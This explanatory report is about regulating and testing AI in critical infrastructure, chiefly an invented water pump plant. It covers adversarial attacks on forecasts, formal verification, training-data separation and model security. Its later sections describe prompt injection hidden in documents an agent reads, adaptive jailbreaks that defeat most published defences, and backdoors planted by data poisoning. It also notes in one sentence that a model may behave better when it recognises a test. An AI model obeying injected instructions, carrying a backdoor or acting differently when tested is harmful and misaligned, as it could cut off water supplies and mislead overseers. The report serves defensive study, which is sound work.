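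The attacker could not see inside the forecasting model. In one version of the experiment, the attacker trained a substitute on the same historical data and attacked that. In another, the attacker queried the real model and estimated its gradient from the answers. On the network where the researchers compared this query method with an attack that had full knowledge of the model, the two did about as much damage. This supports giving a test attacker full access, since hiding the model gave it very little protection.

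Chen and colleagues used the false forecasts to schedule seven simulated generators over ten weeks. Attacks that lowered the forecast led to power cuts on 27% of days with the substitute model and 31% with the query method. The simulated operator held a 3% reserve, but the attacks could lower the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts, over a tenth of demand. Real operators can correct their forecasts during the day and often import power, so the danger to them is probably smaller.

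More recent work looks at other uses of forecasts. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) examines the hours after a blackout, when an operator reconnects customers in stages according to how much power it expects them to draw. False weather data can produce a plan that is infeasible under the actual demand. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) reviews a study in which attacks on forecasts of grid inertia, the property that slows sudden changes in frequency, significantly raised operating costs.

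*Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence for demand forecasters built on language-model technology. A detector combines six small models that examine different features of the incoming data, and a repair step tries to restore the inputs the detector rejects. The tests used two existing attacks on three energy datasets. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was above 0.91 in every case. The repair step removed up to 83% of the error that the attacks added to the inputs. Detection and repair took at most 14.5 milliseconds, within the 16 allowed for some grid messages.

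These are good results, but they do not show how well the detector would withstand an attack designed to evade it. One of the two attacks was built to mislead forecasters and the other to generate realistic anomalies. The 13 broken defences suggest that a purpose-built attack would be more effective.

A detector with a high F1 score can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a detector catches 91% of attacks and wrongly flags 9% of genuine inputs. In a test with equal numbers of both, its F1 score is 0.91. In the pump plant, where nearly all inputs are genuine, it would raise about 26 false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore it or switch it off.

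The same considerations apply if the pump plant adds an anomaly detector that compares the measured water level with the level implied by the flow meters. The tester should attack the detector and the pump AI together, because a real attacker has to deal with both at once. The attack should maximise the fall in the water level while keeping the detector's score below its alarm threshold. If the reservoir still drains, the detector has not protected the plant, even if it catches many crude attacks.

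### Writing the pass mark

European standards do not yet include a numeric robustness requirement that a regulator could copy. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft in support of the AI Act, defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that causes "significantly different and unwanted behaviour". It leaves "small" and "significantly" to be defined for each system. The draft has separate clauses on the choice of attacks, the attacker's knowledge and the acceptance criteria. It also lets providers use other measures when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they can justify this. A national rule should restrict this option, because providers may otherwise replace a demanding attack test with an easier one.

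ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has a report on security testing of AI. According to *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026), the report covers two further parts of a pass mark: how to decide whether each test case has passed, and when the tester may stop. The table gives a complete pass mark for the pump AI, with invented figures.

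| Part of the rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Budget | The approved limits for each input, for up to six hours |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full access to the AI and the bounds checker |
| Harm | An unsafe command that the bounds checker accepts |
| Situations | 315,000 drawn from normal operation, and 1,000 chosen because the reservoir is low or demand is rising fast |
| Automatic search | At least ten random starts per situation, enough steps that doubling them changes nothing, and one attack that uses no gradients |
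| Expert search | Ten working days by a tester who did not help to develop the AI |
| Result | No successful attack at 1.5 times the budget |

The rule counts commands that get past the checker, even if the low-level switch would stop them, because an attacker could repeat such a command until the switch failed.

The zero-failure rule determines the number of situations. If no attack succeeds in 1,000 ordinary situations, up to 0.3% of situations could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence, which is almost one a day. With 315,000 situations, this upper limit falls to one a year. Ten starts of 100 steps for each situation would require 315 million calculations, which take less than nine hours at 10,000 a second. As with the error-rate test, the situations must be genuinely different from one another. The result applies only to the attacks the laboratory used, so the 1,000 difficult situations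 and the expert search are still necessary.

The factor of 1.5 allows for better attacks in future. When a search finds a change that causes harm, a smaller change might also cause harm, and only a proof that covers every input within the budget can rule that out. The factor is a judgement, and a regulator could lower it for plants that repeat the test often.

If the AI fails the test, it is often easier to shrink the budget than to improve the model. In the small forecast, harm begins at an error of 12, so the worst case within the ordinary budget must stay below 12 ÷ 1.5 = 8. It is currently 19, of which temperature contributes 10, rainfall 4 and flow 5. A stricter comparison between weather services could limit the temperature error to 2 °C, which reduces the worst case to 13. Also removing rainfall from the model reduces it to 9, but makes forecasts worse on wet days. Adding a second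 flow meter that halves the possible flow error then reduces it to 6.5, so the forecast passes.

The developer can also retrain the model on attacked inputs, a method called adversarial training. This makes models more robust, but *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* cites studies in which it also made demand and wind forecasts less accurate. A retrained pump AI could therefore pass the attack test but still exceed its error-rate limit. The regulator should require the same version to pass both the attack test and the error-rate test, and the operator should repeat both after each update.

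### Whether attackers have easier options

An attacker who can falsify sensor readings may not need gradients. They could report a full reservoir to make the pumps slow down, or send a stop command directly. Shi and colleagues cite the Industroyer malware, which caused a blackout in 2016 by misusing the protocols that control grid equipment, without having to fool any AI. Carlini and colleagues similarly concede that few real attackers would profit from making a self-driving car misread a road sign.

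This objection is strong when every input comes from inside the plant, because an intruder who controls the plant's network can do more harm by simpler means. A water company with a limited budget should secure that network first. A gradient test would still have some value, because an AI that withstands a deliberate search for harmful inputs will probably also withstand the accidental errors of a failing sensor.

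The objection is much weaker for external data. Chen and colleagues chose temperature forecasts because utilities usually get them from external services, which makes them easier to tamper with than the utility's own systems. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* adds that attackers can study a cloud forecasting service by querying it, without breaking into the operator's network. The pump plant faces this risk only because it uses AI. Its fallback controller reads only the water level, so a false weather forecast can't affect it.

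Small changes are also harder to notice than crude ones. A sudden two-metre jump in the level reading will probably alert an operator or trigger an alarm. An error of 10 centimetres may go unnoticed for hours, and testers can use a gradient attack to find out how much harm it can do in that time.

The regulator can find out how much of the risk comes from the AI by running the same test on the fallback controller. If a 10-centimetre error in the level reading drains the reservoir under both controllers, the operator should spend its money on a second level sensor. If the error drains the reservoir only under the AI, the AI has added a weakness to the plant, and the operator should correct it before the AI controls the pumps.

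## Mathematical guarantees, and tests for language-model agents

A gradient attack that fails does not prove that every attack would fail. In SoundnessBench, a set of 60 questions in a yearly contest for verification tools, the tools must determine whether any input in a given region makes a neural network break a rule. The designers hid some of the rule-breaking inputs where gradient searches rarely find them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest's overall winner found rule-breaking inputs for 45 of the questions, while a deliberately basic tool that searches with projected gradient descent found none.

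Two methods can give the guarantee that an attack test cannot. Formal verification calculates limits on a network's output for every input in a region. Randomised smoothing runs the AI on many noisy copies of an input and guarantees the combined result with a stated confidence.

### Formal verification by hand

The simplest form of verification replaces each input with a range of values and carries the ranges through the network. Take an invented network with two inputs. The first, a, is the error in the water-level reading in units of 10 centimetres. The second, b, is the error in the flow reading in units of 10 cubic metres an hour. Under the attack budget, both lie between −1 and 1. The network has two neurons, which output zero whenever their sum is negative:

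h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, a)

pump speed = 60 − 10h₁ + 5h₂ (in per cent).

Suppose any speed below 42% is unsafe in the situation under test. a − b lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The speed is therefore at least 60 − 20 + 0 = 40%. This bound is below 42%, so it does not prove that the network is safe.

This bound is too pessimistic because it combines h₁ = 2, which requires a = 1, with h₂ = 0, which requires a ≤ 0. The tester can tighten it by splitting the range of a into pieces and repeating the calculation for each.

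| Range of a | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Speed is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 (uncut) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 40% |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 42.5% |

The three pieces cover every possible error within the budget, and the speed never falls below 42.5% in any of them, so the network is safe in this situation. A gradient attack with several random starts would find a speed of 45%, at a = 1 and b = −1. The true worst case is therefore between the proven bound of 42.5% and the attack's 45%, and more cuts would narrow the gap.

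Ranges also work for random forests, on which gradient attacks fail. A tester can add up the lowest output each tree can give within the region to get a lower bound on the trees' total output.

Verification is difficult because the number of pieces can double with every neuron. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify* that it is slow and "NP-complete", which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their method discards parts of the region that cannot contain a counterexample. This can more than halve the time it takes to prove that a controller is stable, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

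### What verification tools can handle

In the main part of the 2026 contest, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions on a single cloud computer. To settle a question, a tool must prove that the network obeys the rule or produce an input that breaks it. The table shows some of the winner's results.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit per question | Questions settled |
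|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Drone flight control | 275 | 6 | 27 seconds | 80 of 80 |
| Prediction of power flows | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 10 minutes | 68 of 69 |
| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

The collision-avoidance questions once took from seconds to days. The winner did worse on a set of image classifiers trained to be provably robust, settling 38 of 60 questions. But 36 of those questions were chosen because the same tool had earlier taken more than 100 seconds or timed out on them.

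The power-flow networks are the closest to critical infrastructure. They predict how a grid should run its generators, and the tools check whether the worst prediction would overload a line, leave supply and demand unbalanced, or push a generator or voltage beyond its limits by more than a set tolerance. The winner proved 62 of these properties and found counterexamples to six. These networks do not control anything. The controllers that Ladner and colleagues describe steer aircraft, drones and other standard test systems, and none runs a power or water network.

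A regulator that required a proof for the pump AI would therefore have no precedent in the contest, but the mathematics should be manageable because the pump AI has five inputs, as many as the collision-avoidance networks, and a small model would be enough for the job. Suitable tools are also becoming easier to build. Vibecheck, which came second, settled 3,108 questions with no wrong answers in the main part, and was written in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

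A proof covers only the rule as written. If the rule is "run the pumps at 60% or more whenever the level is below two metres", the operator can program it into the bounds checker. A proof adds more when readings may be false, because the checker could receive the same false level. The tester can start from the true level and prove that the AI's command stays safe for every reading the budget allows.

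It is also harder to prove that the reservoir cannot run dry over six hours than to prove that one command is safe. Six hours involves 72 decisions, each of which changes the water level that the next one depends on, and the ranges tend to widen at every step. Some of the contest's tools can analyse a controller together with the system it controls, but the regulator has to ask for this explicitly.

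Verification tools can also be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check. Until then, a regulator could require matching results from two tools made by different developers.

Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that broke a rule on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. The proof should therefore leave a margin above the unsafe speed, and the operator should repeat the proof if the model moves to hardware with different precision.

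### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can handle models too large to verify, because it only requires running the model, not analysing its interior. The operator adds random noise to the readings, runs the AI on perhaps 1,000 noisy copies and uses the median of its commands. A small false shift in the readings then has little effect, because the noisy copies with and without the shift largely overlap.

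Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would lead to a safe speed. The median command then stays safe for every false reading closer to the true one than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, 1 for about 84% and 2 for about 97.7%. If only half the copies are safe, the slightest shift could make the median unsafe, so the guaranteed radius R is zero.

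For the level reading, let σ be 10 centimetres. If all 1,000 noisy copies give a safe speed, the zero-failure rule gives a p of at least 99.7% with 95% confidence. The radius is then 27.5 centimetres, well beyond the attack budget of 10 centimetres. That margin also covers the small error from estimating the median from a limited number of copies.

A laboratory that tested 315,000 situations at 95% confidence each could issue almost 16,000 false guarantees. It can reduce the chance of a false guarantee to one in 315,000 per situation, which shrinks the radius only to 22.4 centimetres.

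An attacker who shifts several inputs at once can move further from the true readings. If each input's largest permitted change counts as one unit, shifting all four changeable inputs to their limits gives a distance of √4 = 2. If the noise on each input is also one unit, more than 97.7% of the copies would have to be safe.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed AI, so the plant would have to use that version and accept noisy readings. Adding enough noise to resist a large attack may also make ordinary errors more frequent. For the small pump model, formal verification is better because it needs no noise and leaves no statistical doubt. Smoothing is more useful for large models, such as those that inspect camera images.

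### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

International standards cover both proofs and statistical tests. For an EU project on safety-critical AI, Mavroyiannos and colleagues listed 886 standards and chose parts 1 and 2 of ISO/IEC 24029 for close study because they apply directly to neural network robustness. Part 1 is an overview, and part 2, published in 2023, explains how to use formal methods. Part 3, which covers statistical methods, is still a draft.

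According to the ISO/IEC draft (2025), formal methods require an exact specification of how the network should respond to a disturbance, while some statistical methods leave this implicit in the choice of test data. The draft defines several testable properties, including stability, where the output stays the same, and sensitivity, where it stays within set limits. Reachability is whether a controlled system can end up in a particular state, such as an empty reservoir.

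Reachability is the most important of these for the pump plant, but statistical tests are weakest at checking it. ISO/IEC warns that sampling can miss sequences of decisions that lead to the dangerous state, and recommends sampling only when the network's output is simple enough. The pump AI meets this condition because it has a single output, but sampling can still miss dangerous sequences.

The draft of part 3 suggests measuring robustness against attackers by counting the network's errors under attacks such as projected gradient descent. A developer could therefore follow part 3 in full without mathematically proving that the network is robust. A national rule that cites only "ISO/IEC 24029" would let developers choose this weaker evidence, so it should name part 2 wherever verification is feasible.

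### Why language-model agents are harder to test

Formal verification and randomised smoothing both need a defined region of inputs in which the response should stay safe. For a level reading that can be wrong by up to 10 centimetres, that error sets the region, but text has no natural tolerance. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, and two instructions with no words in common can mean the same thing.

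One set of questions in the 2026 contest, safeNLP, avoids this problem for a narrow task. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters sorts the lists into two classes, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways, drew the smallest box that contains the resulting lists, and asked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winner settled all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A proof covers only the classifier's answers within the box, not the language model that produced the numbers, and a new wording may fall outside the box.

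Language models are far too large for such proofs. They often have billions of parameters, whereas the largest network in the contest has 138 million. One set of questions covers only transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, because transformers, the type of network behind language models, are hard to verify.

Gradient attacks are of limited use as well. They need the model's weights, which many vendors keep secret. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable even when the attacker has the weights, because text changes in discrete steps and a small change of wording can have a large, unpredictable effect.

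An AI agent is especially vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and the material it works on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. If an email or maintenance report contains instructions, the agent may follow them as if they came from the operator. The attacker only needs to get the agent to read a document, which doesn't require breaking into the plant's network. The California grid operator's system, for instance, reads outage requests from other companies.

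Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's safety rules. The defences add warnings to the model's instructions, train the model on known attacks, filter its inputs or outputs, or use a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most.

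The difference came largely from the method of testing. Two of the defences let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list of known ones, but an automated search that learned from each failed attempt succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The researchers gave their attacks ample computing power, so these rates do not mean that a single malicious email would work nine times in ten. But an attacker trying to cut off a town's water could also make many attempts.

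More than 500 human testers took part in an online competition. On a selected set of scenarios, they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the automated search. A laboratory that tests an agent should therefore pay for human experts and tell them how the defence works.

According to a British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, and a delay of several hours would do little to protect a waterworks.

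A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than it would in a real plant.

### Whether an agent may control equipment

The simplest rule is to bar language-model agents from controlling equipment. An inspector can enforce it by checking that the agent has no connection through which it could send a command. A water company would lose little under this rule, because a small predictive model can already run the pumps. More could be lost in work that depends on written reports, such as restoring power after a storm, but an agent could still draft the plan for a human to approve.

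A regulator could instead confine the agent to a checked list of actions. The agent proposes an action, and a conventional program carries it out only if it is on the list and permitted in the plant's current state. The operator then assumes that an attacker controls the agent completely and works out the most damage the permitted actions could cause.

Suppose an agent sets the speed of a town's water pumps, and the list of permitted commands has a minimum speed of 50%. The town uses as much water as the pumps deliver at 60%, and a full reservoir holds six hours' supply. If delivery is proportional to speed, running the pumps at 50% leaves a shortfall of one sixth of the town's use, so a full reservoir lasts 36 hours. During a morning peak that requires 75%, the shortfall is two and a half times as large, and at that rate a full reservoir would last just over 14 hours. A separate program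 that hands control to the fallback controller after six hours of falling levels would prevent a shortage if the reservoir started full. If it started nearly empty, the list would need a higher minimum speed.

This list must be stricter than the pump plant's ordinary bounds checker. The checker stops nine in ten unsafe commands that result from the AI's own errors, but an attacker who controls an agent would always choose commands the checker misses. The operator also has to examine combinations of actions, because opening one valve and closing another may each be harmless but together cut off a district. With ten permitted actions and 12 decisions an hour, there are a trillion possible hourly sequences, so either the list has to be short or the program has to rule out dangerous plant states directly. The agent must also be unable to edit the list.

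The main advantage of confinement is that the safety argument doesn't depend on the language model. The argument still holds when the vendor updates the model, when the weights are secret, and when the model behaves differently in tests than in operation.

Accepting red-team evidence would allow the most freedom. The operator would hire experts to attack the agent, and the regulator would approve it if the attacks failed. The record of the 12 defences is a strong argument against relying on such tests. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence does not prove that it works. The zero-failure rule does not help, because an attacker's next attempt is not a random draw from the attempts that failed. A vendor's update can also make the results obsolete immediately.

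A regulator should therefore refuse an agent control authority by default and make an exception only where the operator can show that the worst permitted sequence of actions is harmless. Red-team testing is then useful for finding ways around the list of permitted actions. Testers should be free to write anything the agent might read, and the agent should fail the test if even one command that is not on the list reaches a controller.

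## Separating training data and securing the deployed model

The error-rate and attack tests mean little if the AI was trained on the test data, or if the version that passed is not the one that runs the pumps. A regulator therefore also needs rules for the training data and the finished model.

"Training-data separation" can mean keeping training data apart from test data, from people and networks that could corrupt it, or from the vendor's other business. A water company with excellent network security may still test its AI on the training data, and a vendor whose AI was tested fairly may still copy the town's records abroad. A rule that requires only "separation" is too vague for inspectors to check, so each meaning needs its own requirement.

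### Separation from test data

A model trained on test data can score well by memorizing it, a common problem called leakage. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which together found leakage affecting 294 papers. They regard this count as a lower bound because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. They also re-examined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars far better than a decades-old statistical method, and found that the advantage disappeared once they corrected the leakage.

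The count covers research papers, so it is weak evidence of how often the models that utilities buy have the same fault. But the pump example shows how easily it can happen. Suppose a developer has four years of five-minute readings and randomly picks 80% of them for training and 20% for testing. The readings just before and just after a test reading each have an 80% chance of being in the training data. The share of test readings with at least one such neighbour in the training data is

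1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%.

Neighbouring readings are almost identical. A reservoir that holds six hours of water at average demand loses only 1.4% of it in five minutes, even with the pumps stopped. A model that looked up the most similar training reading and repeated its answer would do very well in this test but could still fail in the next heatwave.

The developer should therefore split the data by time, for instance by training on the first three years and testing on the fourth. A 30-day gap between the two periods reduces the chance that the same hot spell or sensor fault appears in both sets.

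The data may also need a split by site, depending on what the vendor claims. If the vendor sells one model to many towns, the test should use towns that were not in the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan cite pneumonia models that worked on images from one hospital but not on another's, because the hospitals produced their images slightly differently. A model built for a single town needs only the split by time.

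The test must also give the AI only what it would have known at the time. The pump AI works with forecasts of temperature and rainfall, but a plant's data historian may store only the actual weather. A test on those records would give the AI perfect forecasts. The operator should start archiving forecasts well before it needs them for the test.

A duplicate check can find copies that a split by time misses, such as a month that someone exported twice with different dates. Developers also copy rare events, such as burst mains, so that they appear more often in training. If they do this before splitting the data at random, copies end up on both sides of the split. Near-copies are harder to find than exact copies because readings from different quiet nights are similar. Comparing whole hours helps because an hour contains 12 readings of five inputs, and two separate nights are much less likely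 to match on all 60 values than on the five in a single reading.

Finally, the developer should never see the test set, because a developer who can repeat the test will eventually pass by luck. Under the zero-failure rule, an AI exactly at the error-rate limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tries 20 versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

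Kapoor and Narayanan point to modelling competitions, where an impartial third party keeps the test data until the end. A regulator could likewise have an outside body hold the data and count the attempts. If it allowed five attempts, each would have to meet 99% confidence to keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5%, and the required failure-free run would grow from three years to 4.6 years.

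Data recorded after the model is finished makes the best test set because it cannot have leaked into training. The three-year parallel run, for example, produces such data. The other precautions matter most when the evidence comes from old records or a simulator built on them.

### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker manipulates the training data to change how the model behaves. This can succeed before the model reaches the plant, unlike an attack that alters inputs at run time. A poisoned model may contain a backdoor, which means it works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Ordinary tests usually miss a backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

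In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on poisoning during a language model's initial training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments, and was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

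The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing chat models on a small dataset to comply with harmful requests in response to a trigger.

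These results do not show that 250 false readings would corrupt the pump AI. The experiments used text, and the trigger was a phrase that ordinary documents almost never contain, so little in the clean data contradicted what the model learned about it. The pump AI reads five numbers within known ranges, so genuine readings close to the false ones would probably counteract them.

That protection is weakest in rare conditions. Suppose three years of five-minute readings include 20 mornings above 32 °C, each with a two-hour peak in demand. Those peaks account for 480 of about 315,000 readings, or 0.15%. An attacker who lowered the recorded demand in all 480 would control everything the AI learns about peak demand on hot mornings, while the average error over the year would hardly change.

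The experiments and the hot mornings both suggest that a regulator should require a verified origin for every reading, not for a percentage of them. A 99% requirement would leave more than 3,000 readings unverified, over six times as many as the attacker needs for the hot mornings.

### Keeping attackers away from the training data

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, covers data used to train and operate AI. It advises organisations to use authoritative sources as far as possible and to record where their data came from in a cryptographically signed database, according to a summary, Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre* (2025).

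**Write access** determines who can change the data. At the pump plant, only the program that copies readings from the historian should be able to add new ones. An engineer who corrects a faulty reading should need a colleague's approval, and the original value should stay on file.

**Recorded origin** means each reading is stored with its sensor, its time and every later change. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary NIST draft, gives data inventories and provenance the highest of three priorities. It also calls for organisations to record changes that a training program makes only in memory. For instance, a step that fills gaps in the readings may leave no trace in the stored files. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the comments on the draft as under review.

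**Signed dataset versions** show whether the data has changed since approval. A program calculates a hash, a short value that changes if even one reading changes, and the data's owner signs it with a secret key. The training program then rejects any dataset whose hash does not match the signed one.

A signature does not show that the readings were true. If an attacker tampers with the flow meter, the operator will sign the false readings too. The operator can catch some of them with a water balance, since the water pumped in minus the water used must equal the change in the reservoir's volume. An attacker who wants demand to look lower must then also falsify the level or the pump flow and keep all the values consistent.

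**One-way transfer** mainly protects the pumps. CISA recommends that plants push data out to AI systems instead of giving those systems lasting access to the control network, and that they use one-way transfer where data must reach business networks. A data diode can physically enforce one-way transfer because it has a transmitter on the plant's side and only a receiver on the other, so an intruder on the training server cannot use the data link to reach the pumps.

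### Limits on the vendor's use of the data

An attacker can use plant data without altering it. Several years of readings from the pump plant show at what hours the reservoir is lowest and how quickly it empties. CISA warns that collecting operational data in one place can help attackers plan a more targeted attack. It also notes that companies based abroad may have to follow orders from their own government that go against a customer's interests.

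A contract should therefore name the countries where the vendor may store the data and those from which its staff may access it, because an engineer can log in to a server from another country. The contract should also set a date for deleting the data. Even after deletion, a model trained on the readings may retain some of their patterns. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282 describes attacks that reconstruct sensitive training data from a model's outputs. The operator should therefore limit copies of the model as well as copies of the data.

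A vendor allowed to combine records from 30 towns can probably build a better model for a small town with only a year of its own data, and a ban on reuse would prevent this. But if the data is combined, poisoned records from one badly protected town could corrupt the model for the other 29. A reasonable rule would forbid reuse unless the operator gives written permission for a named purpose, and would require the vendor to keep each town's data separable so that it can remove one town's records and retrain.

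### Zones and security levels

Signed data is of little use if an intruder can replace the finished model. The main standards for securing industrial control systems are the IEC 62443 series. IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, develops the series with the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for automation engineers. Under these standards, an operator groups its equipment into zones by risk and identifies the communication links between zones, called "conduits". It then assigns each zone and conduit a target security level from 1 to 4.

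Each higher level protects against more capable attackers. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks by simple means. The highest level covers attackers with sophisticated means, extensive resources, specific knowledge of control systems and high motivation, according to ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles whitepaper*.

A zone can have a different level for each of the standard's seven basic requirements. The table gives invented targets for the control zone, where the pump AI runs, and the training zone, where the developer builds new versions.

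| Basic requirement | Control zone | Training zone |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying users and devices | 3 | 3 |
| Limiting what each user may do | 3 | 3 |
| Integrity of the system | 3 | 3 |
| Confidentiality of data | 1 | 2 |
| Restricted data flow | 3 | 3 |
| Timely response to events | 3 | 2 |
| Availability | 3 | 1 |

The training zone can be out of service for a week without affecting the pumps, so its availability level is low. Its integrity level matches the control zone's because a model corrupted in the training zone will later control the pumps. An operator who treats the training server as ordinary office IT would miss this integrity requirement. The bounds checker should also have its own zone, so an intruder who takes over the AI's computer cannot widen the checker's limits.

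Unlike a safety integrity level, which specifies a failure rate, a security level stands for a set of yes-or-no checks. A zone reaches security level 3 when it passes every check on the list for that level, directly or through a substitute measure. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), which are lecture notes, distinguish the level a product is capable of from the level a plant achieves, which must be at least the target. A controller certified for level 3 achieves much less if someone installs it with a default password, so the inspector has to examine the plant as well as the certificate.

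ISA presents the series as a framework for securing industrial AI too. In December 2025, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) added guidance for internet-connected industrial devices, and the drafting committee is revising parts of the series for new technologies. But network security alone does not stop a poisoned model, because the file may come from the right developer, through the right conduit, with valid passwords.

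### Model files, inventories and remote access

Model files can be signed in the same way as datasets. The developer signs the version that passed the tests, and the plant's computer loads only that version. The operator should add a second signature with its own key, so that someone who steals the developer's key still cannot install a model.

The signature has to cover the model's settings as well as its parameters. For example, a 5% increase in the factor that converts the level sensor's signal into metres would make the AI read a true level of 2.00 metres as 2.10, even with the parameters unchanged. This 0.10-metre error is the largest level error in the attack budget.

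An inventory shows the operator where each model runs and what depends on it. CISA recommends listing all AI components and asking vendors for a software bill of materials, a list of the software components in a product. A complete inventory is hard to compile because some control devices now come with built-in AI that the buyer may not know about. For AI used in cyber defence, Megas and colleagues would also list access keys, agents and each system's permissions. Listing these would also be useful for a pump AI. A regulator can test an inventory by scanning the plant's network for components that are not on it.

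Vendors often want remote access to maintain their products. CISA advises operators to route new connections through the plant's existing buffer network or a "jump host", a single guarded computer that all outside sessions must pass through. It also suggests asking whether the vendor's product can run without continuous internet access. The pump AI needs that access only for weather forecasts, so its vendor doesn't need a permanent connection. The operator can open a session when there is work to do and close it afterwards.

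### Time limits for detection and withdrawal

CISA tells operators to include attacks on AI in their incident plans and to work out how to bypass a failed AI system, but it sets no deadlines. A regulator can derive a deadline from the plant's safeguards.

Suppose a compromised model lets the water fall to the low-level switch once a day, which adds about 1% a day to the chance that the town loses its water. If the regulator accepts the same yearly risk from compromised models as from AI errors, 0.1%, and assumes one compromise in ten years, each may carry a risk of

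0.001 × 10 = 1%.

The operator therefore has about one day to detect the compromise and withdraw the model. The figure of ten years is a guess, since nobody can measure how often attackers will succeed. If the regulator assumed one compromise a year, a single demand on the switch would carry ten times the permitted risk, and the operator would have to withdraw the model before the water first reached the mark.

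Withdrawing a compromised model can take less than five minutes, because the fallback controller can take over before the AI's next decision. Detecting the compromise takes longer. The plant's computer can recalculate the model's fingerprint every hour, which would reveal a replaced file but not a model that someone poisoned before it was signed.

The switch acting can be a sign that the model has been poisoned. If the AI stays within its error-rate limit, the switch should act only about once in ten years, so the operator can withdraw the AI the first time it does and keep it out of use until engineers have found the cause. Each compromise then causes at most one demand on the switch, however long the attacker spent preparing it.

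Restoring the previous version of the AI may not help, because it may have learned from the same poisoned data. The operator needs records of which dataset each version used, and should run the fallback controller until it finds a version trained on clean data. Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor either. When Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned language models on clean text, the backdoor weakened only slowly, and at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. It is safer to remove the poisoned data and train a new model from scratch.

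### The draft standard prEN 18282

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 leaves out conventional network security, so it complements IEC 62443. It has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to and resolving data poisoning and "model poisoning" (in which an attacker corrupts a pre-trained component), and on limiting their effects. DIN's public enquiry on the draft in Germany ran until 15 July 2026.

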